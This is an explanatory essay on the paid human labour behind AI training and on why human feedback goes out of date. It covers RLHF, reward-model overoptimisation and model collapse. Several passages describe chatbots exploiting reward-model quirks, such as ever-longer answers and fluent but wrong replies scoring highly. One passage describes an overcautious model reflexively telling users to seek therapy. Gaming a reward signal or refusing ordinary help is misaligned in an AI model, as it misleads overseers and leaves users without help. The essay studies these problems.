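# Why human-in-the-loop labour matters for the safety and cultural robustness of deployed AI models

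## The people behind AI models and the claim that models depend on them

Human-in-the-loop labour is the paid work that people do to train, test and review AI models. Data workers, as researchers call them, write example answers, rate or correct what a model produces, and try to make the model behave badly. Many are contractors for intermediary companies that sell the results to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This work, before and after a model's release, makes up the model's human layer.

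Some researchers who study this workforce argue that developers cannot stop relying on it once a model is built. Without continuing human feedback, they say, models would be more brittle and less aligned with what people intend, especially where mistakes are dangerous or the right answer depends on culture. Developers have a reason to want to do without these workers, since people are slower and more expensive than software. Users cannot tell from a chatbot's reply how much human judgment went into it.

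### How people shape one answer

Suppose a woman in Dar es Salaam asks a chatbot, in Swahili, whether she can take ibuprofen in addition to the tablets she took an hour ago. Several rounds of training shaped the reply, and people contributed to each round in a different way.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict each next word from the words before it. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic drew on the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models, according to an unofficial Chinese version of the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks). People wrote much of that text, but seldom as data workers, and hardly anyone judges answers at this stage. A pretrained model can plausibly continue a passage about painkillers, but it has not yet learned to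 respond to a question about them with an answer, or to take care in doing so.

In fine-tuning, a data worker writes a question that a user might ask and the reply a good assistant would give, and the developer trains the model on many such pairs until it imitates them. In a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza follows one of these workers, who is given the pseudonym Katya. The feature is available in extract as beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* and in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Katya had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the field. She then found work through Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people on her project wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made each answer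 ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then checked it.

Another worker then compares two replies to the ibuprofen question. One gives a dose straight away, while the other first asks which tablets the woman has already taken. The worker prefers the second, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers could not pay people to compare every answer a model produces in training, so they use the labels to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. The chatbot then generates answers in bulk, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It applies a limited number of human judgments, including their mistakes, to far more answers than anyone ever reads.

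In AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. The developer gives the model written instructions about what makes one answer better than another, and the model produces the labels or scores. When these are used for reinforcement learning, the method is usually abbreviated as RLAIF. People are still involved, though less directly, because someone writes the instructions and the judging model has usually learned what counts as a good answer partly from earlier human labels.

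Human judgment is needed less where software can check an answer. Code either runs or fails, so a model can learn programming by trial and error. 凤凰网 explains that financial analysis and advertising copy have no comparable test, and that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write criteria to serve as one. For the ibuprofen question, the criteria might include whether the model checked what she had taken and named the warning signs of an overdose. The pharmacist writes the criteria once and may never see a reply, because a grader, which can itself be a model, applies them to every new answer.

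Training models in mathematics takes more human work than one might expect, given that the subject has definite answers. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes how a student, R, worked for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. R proposed a problem with one final answer, and the model was given that answer and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. R marked the first wrong line and wrote a correct step, and the model tried again from there. It typically took up to three or four corrections before all the reasoning was correct. Other mathematicians on the platform also had to approve each problem.

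Before releasing a model, developers use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave badly in order to find its faults. A specialist might pose as a nurse who insists that the usual limit on ibuprofen does not apply to her, and see whether the model agrees. According to the same Chinese version of the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic recruits workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on crowd workers, and so does the card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. People therefore still work on current models, though the presence of these sections does not show how much the models depend on them.

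Human review can continue once the chatbot is in use. Mercor next offered Katya work on what appeared to be real users' conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She scored how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. A reviewer in that position who knows Tanzanian pharmacies could notice that the Swahili reply names a brand they do not stock.

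Few of these workers see more than their own part of the process. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a Mercor project on social work with hundreds of contractors. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, belongs to a team of 40 that writes assignments for the model from fictional case files. A separate team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information for training. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training or for what purpose. Data workers can therefore testify in detail about what they did, but seldom about how it changed the model.

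### Who does the work, and what it pays

For most of the past decade, the typical data worker labelled images or short texts for very little money. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Posada, a Yale sociologist who spent years studying Venezuelan data workers. Venezuelans became some of the industry's most important workers during their country's economic collapse. In 2018 they made up as much as 75% of the workforce at companies such as Mighty AI and Scale AI, according to Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) reports Posada's finding that some earned as little as 50 cents an hour during the pandemic.

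Workers and researchers told Rest of World that that kind of work became scarce and badly paid as generative AI spread. Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for simple tasks, ended its hourly programme in Venezuela in 2021 and left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, according to the news site Infobae's account of an essay that Posada published in Rest of World on 19 November 2026.

Demand has moved towards people with credentials. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, describes white-collar gigs that became more common throughout 2026, often paying $100 an hour or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers, and coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the recruits. Investors value Surge at $25 billion and Mercor at $10 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives'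 *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The $1,000 an hour in that title is far above any rate in the ordinary listings sampled in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a story from the Wall Street Journal.

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist advising on a medical tool, Mercor | up to $250 | Mint |
| US physician evaluating AI answers, Outlier | up to $180 | Infobae |
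| Poet, Mercor | up to $150 | Mint |
| Mathematician writing problems, Outlier | $50 advertised | circe |
| Mathematician reviewing others' problems, Outlier | $25 | circe |
| Copywriter, Mercor | from $45 | beSpacific |
| Swahili work in Tanzania, Outlier | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines, Outlier | up to $7.50 | Infobae |
| Venezuelan data work during the pandemic | as little as $0.50 | Democracy Now! |

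The American physician's rate is 24 times the Tagalog speaker's. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, presents the two rates as pay for the same work, but Infobae describes them as different jobs, one for doctors who assess medical answers and one for work in a language. The ratio therefore mixes the effects of country, credential and task. The rates are also only weak evidence against the claim about culture. If local knowledge were what developers most lacked, one might expect them to bid up its price, and the listings for Swahili and Tagalog show no sign of this. But low local wages would hold those rates down however valuable the labels were.

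Better-paid specialists have joined the workforce without replacing low-paid labellers. AFP spoke to Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of an 800-member labellers' association in Nairobi, about annotating crime-scene images so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. Such work generally pays a few dollars.

Nobody has a good count of the people who do data work. A 2023 World Bank report, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, put the number of online gig workers at between 154 and 435 million, but data work is only part of that. Company figures are not much clearer. Mint describes Mercor's 30,000 contractors as people hired over the course of 2025, 凤凰网 describes them as professionals active in a given week, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) says the company pays them a total of more than $4 million every day.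 If that last description is right, the average is around $133 per person per day, or about an hour and twenty minutes of work at $100 an hour. Probably most contractors work short days and many earn a good deal less than the headline rates, though either alone could explain the average.

### What the proponents say

A February 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, gathered arguments that AI models depend on people. Mark Graham, who studies online labour at Oxford, argued that models would be more brittle and more misaligned without human work. Kai-Hsin Hung argued that models drift unless people keep giving them feedback. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist whom Posada counts among the pioneers of research on data work, considers data from people indispensable. The article reports expert opinion and contains no experiment.

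Brittleness here means a tendency to fail on inputs that differ slightly from familiar ones. For example, a model might handle the ibuprofen question in textbook Swahili but fail when the woman uses slang or misspells the drug. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developers, users or affected people intend. A small example would be a reply that confidently names a dose because confident replies please people.

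Graham, Hung and Casilli make slightly different claims. The claim that human data are indispensable could be true only of the past, since today's chatbots learned from human writing and human ratings. The claim that models drift without continuous feedback is a much bolder prediction about the future, and it doesn't follow from the first, because a model that depended entirely on people for its training may not need them later.

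Much of the wider literature blurs these two meanings of dependence. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) presents David Nemer and André Sobal's argument that AI systems are "heteromated", meaning dependent on human labour. They say this labour gives the systems their meaning, data and usefulness, rather than just supplementing automation. Rani and Dhir, of the International Labour Organization, argue similarly in *The Artificial Intelligence illusion* that AI's success depends on an invisible workforce. Both pairs are persuasive about how companies build these systems, but whether a finished system gets worse when the people leave is a separate question. Nemer and Sobal also hold that global economic inequality sustains the work. This is in tension with the strong form of the claim, because if some tasks went to people because their labour was cheap, software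 might do those tasks perfectly well.

Proponents of the claim that safety depends on data workers have an interest in it, though this doesn't settle whether it is true. The claim gives unions and labour scholars an argument for better conditions, and it gives brokers a sales pitch. For example, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in the story that Mint carried, that many of the company's experts feel responsible for making models accurate and thoughtful.

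Developers' spending on human experts is evidence that human expertise still helps models improve, but it is weak evidence about whether an existing model would become less safe without it. Mercor's contractors alone cost $4 million a day, or close to $1.5 billion a year, and companies do not usually spend such sums on work they consider useless. The projects that workers describe, though, are mostly about reaching new abilities, such as longer chains of mathematical reasoning or a usable case file for a social worker. circe attributes the high rates to laboratories that will pay heavily for a few more points on a reasoning benchmark.

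### Four claims in one

The claim as its proponents state it bundles together four propositions, and each could be true or false on its own:

1. Human feedback must continue after the first training.
2. It matters most on safety-critical tasks, where a wrong answer can cause serious harm.
3. It matters most on culturally sensitive tasks.
4. Quality falls when developers reduce it.

A released model's internal settings stay as the developer left them, so it is not obvious that the model needs continuing feedback. Drift has to come from distribution shift, when the world, the users or their questions move away from the training data, or from the developer's later rounds of training. Evidence for continuing feedback would therefore have to show that old feedback goes out of date, or that further training without fresh feedback does damage. The supply of labour does not look very steady either.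 *I Work in Hollywood* recounts its author signing up for 20 hours a week over two months and getting about 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project closed without notice. Katya's first project stopped after two days. However, a developer may start one project as another ends, so broken contracts for workers are compatible with a fairly even flow of labels.

The claim that models depend most on human feedback in safety-critical tasks requires a comparison with other tasks. If physicians found dangerous errors in a model's medical answers, that would show that expert review is useful in medicine. To support the claim, the same cut in feedback would have to worsen an answer about ibuprofen more than it worsens a packing list. Error counts also don't measure harm, because a model could make fewer mistakes about drugs than about luggage and still do far more damage.

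Claims about cultural robustness face the same problem of comparison, and the causes of any difference are also hard to separate. Cultural robustness means behaving acceptably across languages and communities, including those poorly represented in the training data. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.7 card that the quality of Claude's output differs between languages. A shortage of Swahili raters could produce such a difference, but so could a shortage of Swahili text in pretraining, and only the shortage of raters would support the claim.

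The claim that quality falls with less human feedback is the easiest to test directly, and the answer surely depends on how much feedback a developer cuts. The first few thousand preference labels may improve a model greatly, while the millionth adds almost nothing. A study that compares some human feedback with none can therefore find a huge effect without showing what would happen if a company cut a third of its raters.

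### Four ways to reduce the human layer

Developers can reduce the human labour behind a model in different ways, and a finding about one way does not necessarily apply to the others.

The simplest way to remove people is to put nothing in their place. If nobody reads a chatbot's Swahili conversations, a bad answer about ibuprofen stands until a user complains or comes to harm. Replacing human feedback with AI labels keeps the feedback coming, and may even increase it because AI labels are much cheaper. The worry is that the judging model may share the chatbot's blind spots. If neither has learned which painkillers Tanzanian pharmacies sell, the judging model won't flag the chatbot's mistakes about them.

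A developer can also keep reusing old labels, but these record human judgments of an earlier model's answers, based on the medical advice and social norms of the time. Labels from 2024 don't cover kinds of error that first appeared in 2026.

Finally, a company can keep its workers but weaken their contribution, and headcount will not show the change. Nearly all of the more than 30 workers Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae. The technology writer Molly White points to research on North American data workers in which unions and their partners argue that workers' lack of control over the process lowers their output and makes AI systems riskier. Workers can also automate the work themselves. Mercor's spokeswoman admitted, in a story carried by Mint, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique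 the AI. A label made this way enters the dataset as a human judgment although a model produced it.

Keeping the four separate prevents some bad arguments on both sides. If a model learns as well from AI labels as from human ones in an experiment, that supports replacing human labellers for the tasks tested, but it doesn't justify ending human review of conversations after release. Similarly, if a company's product gets worse after it dismisses its reviewers, that doesn't show that good AI labels would have failed.

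No public study has yet removed the human labour behind a deployed frontier model and measured the result. A proper test would build two versions of one pretrained model that differ only in their human feedback, release them to similar groups of users, and count failures over many months. It would count failures on dangerous questions separately from failures on questions that require local knowledge. Only a handful of companies could run this test. They would have to give some users a version they had reason to think less safe, and they would have little incentive to publish an unflattering result. Some may have made partial comparisons internally. The public evidence is more indirect. Training experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually use smaller models and short runs. Companies that cut their reviewers provide evidence from real deployments, but many other things change at the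 same time.

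## Theory of why human feedback goes out of date

Developers use preference labels to score answers the model writes after training has changed it. Most of the theory of why feedback goes out of date concerns the widening gap between the answers people judged and the answers the model now gives, which follows from the mathematics of RLHF.

### From comparisons to scores

Take the two replies to the ibuprofen question. Suppose a reward model gives 2 to the reply that first asks about the earlier tablets, and 1 to the reply that names a dose straight away. Developers turn the gap between two scores into a prediction about raters with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it in a form equivalent to this one, where r is the reward:

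$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the reply that asks first scores higher by 1, about 73% of raters should prefer it. The share is 50% for equal scores, 88% for a difference of 2, and 95% for a difference of 3.

To fit a reward model, the developer uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from the raters' choices. The developer adjusts the model until it makes the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The gap between the scores widens if nearly all raters prefer the cautious reply and narrows if they split evenly.

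A reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Adding 10 to every score does not change the predicted probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another. A score of 2 therefore does not show that an answer is good, and a reward model can correctly rank two dangerous answers without marking either as dangerous. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on the training of Meta's chatbot of the same name, reports that both answers were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons in its safety data. Meta had its raters record whether the answers were safe separately from which one they preferred.

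### The training objective

With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the chatbot to maximise this quantity:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The first term is the average score the reward model gives the chatbot's answers over many questions. All of the raters' influence comes through this term. On its own, it would push the chatbot towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, however strange.

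The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the one that has already learned from human-written examples. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of each answer's probability now divided by its probability at the start. An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. If training made every answer the chatbot now gives ten times as likely as before, the divergence would be the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. The number τ sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence.

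The penalty is a precaution against errors in the reward model and contains no information about which answers are good. Developers have sometimes set it very low. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early Anthropic assistant for which τ was 0.001, so a divergence of 100 lowered the reward by a tenth of a point. They suspected that they could have left the penalty out.

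A larger penalty would not necessarily have given them a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the penalty and found that true quality depended only on how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point. The penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, but it makes sense, because a penalty can keep a chatbot inside the region where the reward model is reliable without making that region larger.

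### Answers that no rater has judged

At the start of training, the chatbot gives answers much like the ones raters compared. Each round of training makes high-scoring answers more common. Before long the chatbot mostly gives kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the labelled data, and the reward model scores them by extrapolation.

Gao and colleagues use the length of answers as an example. Suppose that in the labelled data the longer replies about ibuprofen were usually better, because they listed the warning signs of an overdose. A reward model could learn that longer is better. The chatbot would then write longer and longer replies, with no label to show that the extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

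Reward models have the least evidence about the best answers. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the initial model's answers mostly deserve low rewards, so a reward model fitted to them is trained on few excellent answers. Yet training then steers the model towards excellent answers, or answers that resemble them.

Bai and colleagues tested for the problem by splitting their labels in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a chatbot against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two sets of scores agreed closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the chatbot higher than the other one did, which suggests that the chatbot was exploiting quirks in one half of the labels. The test probably understates the problem, because both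 halves came from the same workers judging the same models, so it would miss any mistake common to both.

In one example of such a mistake, Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies by hand to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with errors in it. The reward models strongly favoured the fluent one. The researchers suspected that this was because the models had been trained only on answers from language models. Reward models might also favour a confident but wrong reply about painkillers.

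*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy fell when either the questions or the answers were unfamiliar, and that the reward model was more sensitive to unfamiliar answers. New users mainly bring new questions, while further training produces new answers, so the finding suggests that a developer's own training makes a reward model out of date faster than the public does. The work came from Scale AI, which sells human labels and so gains from the idea that old ones expire, though the result agrees with what its competitors' customers found.

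### The overoptimisation law

Overoptimisation means training a model so hard against a reward model that the reward score rises while the true quality of the answers falls. Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of an enormous number of answers, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. These smaller models represented the imperfect reward model used in ordinary training.

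They then applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot itself stays the same, writes n answers to a question, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n is easier to reason about, since a larger n simply means a harder search for a high score. For this method they found:

$$\text{true reward} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

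Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measures how quickly true reward rises at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 and b is 0.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can also calculate how many answers the search has to go through.

| Distance d | Answers per question, roughly | True reward |
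|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

True reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, then falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and 0 at d = 4. Zero is the average quality of the starting model. At that point, after searching 24 million answers, the developer would do no better than by taking the first one, and any further search would do worse. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

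In general the peak lies at d = a/2b and has a height of a²/4b, so halving b doubles both the best result and the distance at which it occurs. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b. More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference to true reward, but using four times as many labels raised it substantially. This is some evidence against the cheapest way to save on raters, which is to get more out of existing labels.

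Gao and colleagues chose the law's form after searching only up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then held up to 60,000, which is some reason to trust it. For reinforcement learning they fitted a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on preference labels, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve describes them, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

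This set-up does not directly test the claim about human labour, because no person judged anything in the main experiments. The authors note that their design leaves out the mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want. A human rater might prefer an answer that only looks correct. Such errors would add to those the law describes, so the law may well overestimate how far a developer can safely go.

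Anthropic ran into something similar in real safety training. Early in the project, many of its models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. In this case, the chatbot reached the limit of its safety labels first. Its harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the labelled data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within theirs.

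However, more of the same labels might not have helped. Workers in the red-teaming task had picked the more harmful of two replies. This helped find faults but produced hardly any examples of a skilful reply to a dangerous request. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness questions, and recommended that others ask workers to choose the best reply instead.

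### Weekly relabelling at Anthropic and Meta

If a reward model fails on answers nobody has judged, the obvious remedy is to have somebody judge them. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and fits a new reward model to fresh labels before each one. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the final true reward goes up by

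$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same gain, so the second set of labels helps far more than the twentieth. The gain also grows with d, so a developer who wants to change the starting model only a little has little need of fresh labels. Relabelling does not reduce the losses contained in α, which come from ordinary noise in the labels. The derivation assumes that every stage behaves like the first and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption and expected the formula to fail once the stages became very short.

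Anthropic was already doing this. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from their best current chatbot, mixed these comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and chatbots from scratch. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. They had too few labels for high-scoring answers, and expected a chatbot trained to score highly to produce more of these answers for crowdworkers to compare. They worried that such chatbots give less varied answers, so they used several versions at once.

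Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained only on the older labels, but the newer chatbot also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled experiment on two chatbots that differed only in their comparison data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers by the original model. The other learned from the same total, with about 15,000 each from the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly rounds. Workers again clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the fresher mixture.

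This experiment is the best direct evidence that fresh labels are more useful than old ones, because the two datasets were the same size. It doesn't show whether safety labels go out of date sooner than others, because both chatbots were trained only for helpfulness and the weekly rounds included no red teaming. Only a third of the better dataset came from the weekly rounds. The workforce also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought the later workers were probably better, so some of the gain may have come from better raters rather than newer answers.

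Meta followed a similar routine on a much larger scale for Llama 2, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own. Raters worked in weekly batches, and Meta collected new preferences on its latest models before each new round of training. Meta said a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is trained on the new kinds of answers. It trained five successive RLHF versions.

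The gains look large, although their size depends on the judge. Meta's reward models rated Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. The last version won more than 60% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge. The result was closer to a draw when human evaluators used a different set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. The largest Llama 2 model won 36% of those comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost about a third.

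None of this isolates the effect of fresh labels, because each new version had more labels as well as newer ones, and Meta added a second training method towards the end. Meta's researchers checked for overoptimisation by comparing their scores with those from a more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no sign of it and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason, which is plausible but still a guess.

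In *Llama 2*, newer training data was not always better. The chatbot's third version trained only on answers from the second and got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry, so Meta brought back the best answers from all earlier versions. Meta also kept old public preference data in the mix, since this did no apparent harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. After 27,540 human-written or human-checked examples, Meta found that the chatbot's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, so it stopped buying such examples and moved its annotation effort to comparisons.

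Neither project derived the weekly interval from a theory, and the right interval presumably depends on how fast the model is changing. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same cycle for agents that carry out instructions such as building a tower, with 55,000 recorded episodes in the first of two rounds. It leaves open how much new data each round needs and how best to alternate training with collection. *RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated relabelling effective but naturally expensive and slow, which is a reason to do it less often.

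### How many labels, and how reliable

A recent result gives some idea of what a fixed stock of labels can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that under certain assumptions the achievable improvement grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more training cannot find better answers and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead.

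The logarithm comes from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve, and labels give information only about the answers they cover. The developer can then do no better than choose the best labelled answer. The best of many draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases, just as the tallest person in a city is not much taller than the tallest in a town.

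So going from a thousand labels to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In the simplest version of the formula, randomly discarding a third of those million labels would lower the ceiling by one or two per cent. This counts against the claim that quality falls whenever developers reduce human feedback. But the formula concerns average reward, and a rare answer that kills someone hardly changes an average. Real cuts also aren't random. If the discarded third included every Swahili comparison, the loss for the woman in Dar es Salaam could be large while the overall figure barely changed.

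Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm fitted the results closely. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, so we can be more certain that the growth is slow than of its exact shape. The pattern also held when 33.6% of the labels differed from the judge's true preference.

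The paper's theory is about the quantity of labels more than their age. It assumes that someone chose the pairs to compare without knowing which answers were good, whereas weekly relabelling deliberately compares answers from a model that has already improved. The paper leaves that case, and tests with human raters, to future work.

The raters in their experiment also erred at random and mostly on close calls, which is an easier kind of noise to handle. Real disagreement can have a pattern. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard methods treat a 3-to-2 vote between two answers the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Their method estimates each rater's reliability from how often that rater's choices match the inferred consensus, then gives disputed pairs less weight in training. They report better results than the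 standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

This seems a sensible repair for ordinary carelessness, but it is riskier where raters disagree because they know different things. Suppose three raters in Ohio prefer a reply that recommends a particular brand of painkiller, and two in Tanzania reject it because no pharmacy there sells it. If this happens repeatedly, the method may well mark the Tanzanians as unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that their inferred preference is a statistical summary, not a claim that each question has one right answer, but training still moves the chatbot towards that summary. Collecting new labels from the same mix of raters would not help, because it would repeat the pattern.

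### Where the need for fresh labels ends

The mathematics supports the claim that models need continuing feedback only if developers keep training them. A fixed reward model is useful only until the model being trained has moved a certain distance from its starting point. To train it further, a developer needs new judgments of its new answers. A chatbot whose training has stopped moves no further from its starting point, so the overoptimisation law gives no reason to expect it to get worse from month to month.

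Human feedback can go out of date when the world changes, even if the model has barely changed. Liu and colleagues cite an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers the reply that names Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that names Jacob Zuma. That label is correct while Ramaphosa is in office, but once he leaves, training on it teaches the model the wrong answer. The equations of RLHF don't describe how quickly labels go out of date in this way.

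The equations also don't specify who does the judging. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both got their results with a model as the judge. *CAFE* (2026), a method for training AI search agents, goes further and removes people from the cycle. It alternates 100 steps of training the agent with an update to the feedback, five times, and uses a single model as both agent and critic. The schedule is meant to keep the feedback up to date as the model changes, which is also the reason Meta gave for its weekly batches.

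Fresh labels help only if the person or model supplying them can still tell good from bad among the new answers. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the judge was right by definition, however strange the answers became. A real AI judge may become unreliable on unfamiliar answers. Human raters also have weaknesses that training can exploit, such as a liking for answers that agree with them. Only an experiment can settle whether a pharmacist or a second model is the better judge of new answers to a question in Swahili.

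## Theory and simulations of models trained on machine output

Developers can use less human writing, as well as less human judgment, by training each model on text written by an earlier one. Over many generations, this can cause model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety. The risk of collapse is probably the best-known theoretical argument that AI needs people.

### Why rare cases vanish first

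Suppose a model fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to 100 measurements of people's heights. It generates 100 new heights from that curve, a second model fits a curve to those, and so on, without anyone measuring more people.

The usual method of fitting is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures spread around the sample's own average, and the sample lies closer to that average than to the true one. With n measurements, the expected variance in the next generation is

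$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

With 100 measurements, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation, so about 37% of the original remains after 100 generations (0.99^100). The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more variance raise the average.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero in the long run even if the underestimate is corrected so that each estimate is right on average. This happens because random errors multiply from one generation to the next. If one generation overestimates the variance by 10% and the next underestimates it by 10%, 99% of the original variance is left.

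The narrowing affects unusual heights most. At the start, about 1 person in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the average. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, the model generates a height that far from the average about once in 1.4 million. The share within one original standard deviation rises from 68% to 90%, so someone who tested the model only on people of near-average height might think it had improved.

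Categories can disappear in the same way. If 1% of questions are in Swahili and a model generates 100 questions for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in Swahili. For a language with a 10% share, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Once a category has disappeared, no later model in the loop can recover it.

Real datasets are far too large to lose all their Swahili in one round, but they contain much rarer material. Suppose 1 question in 100 is in Swahili and 1 in 10,000 concerns a dangerous combination of drugs. If the two are independent, only one question in a million is both. This rarity is the best theoretical reason to expect safety and cultural robustness to suffer before average quality does. Shumailov and colleagues point out that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups, but they did not test any minority language.

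### Replacing human text or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it generate a continuation of each passage. They used these continuations, a dataset as large as the original, to train the next generation. They repeated this for nine generations.

The experiment measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later rounds included no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more of the most predictable text, but also some text that the original model would almost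 never have produced.

When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly. These models also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the retained articles may not account for the whole difference. Still, keeping a small amount of human text seems to have prevented most of the decline.

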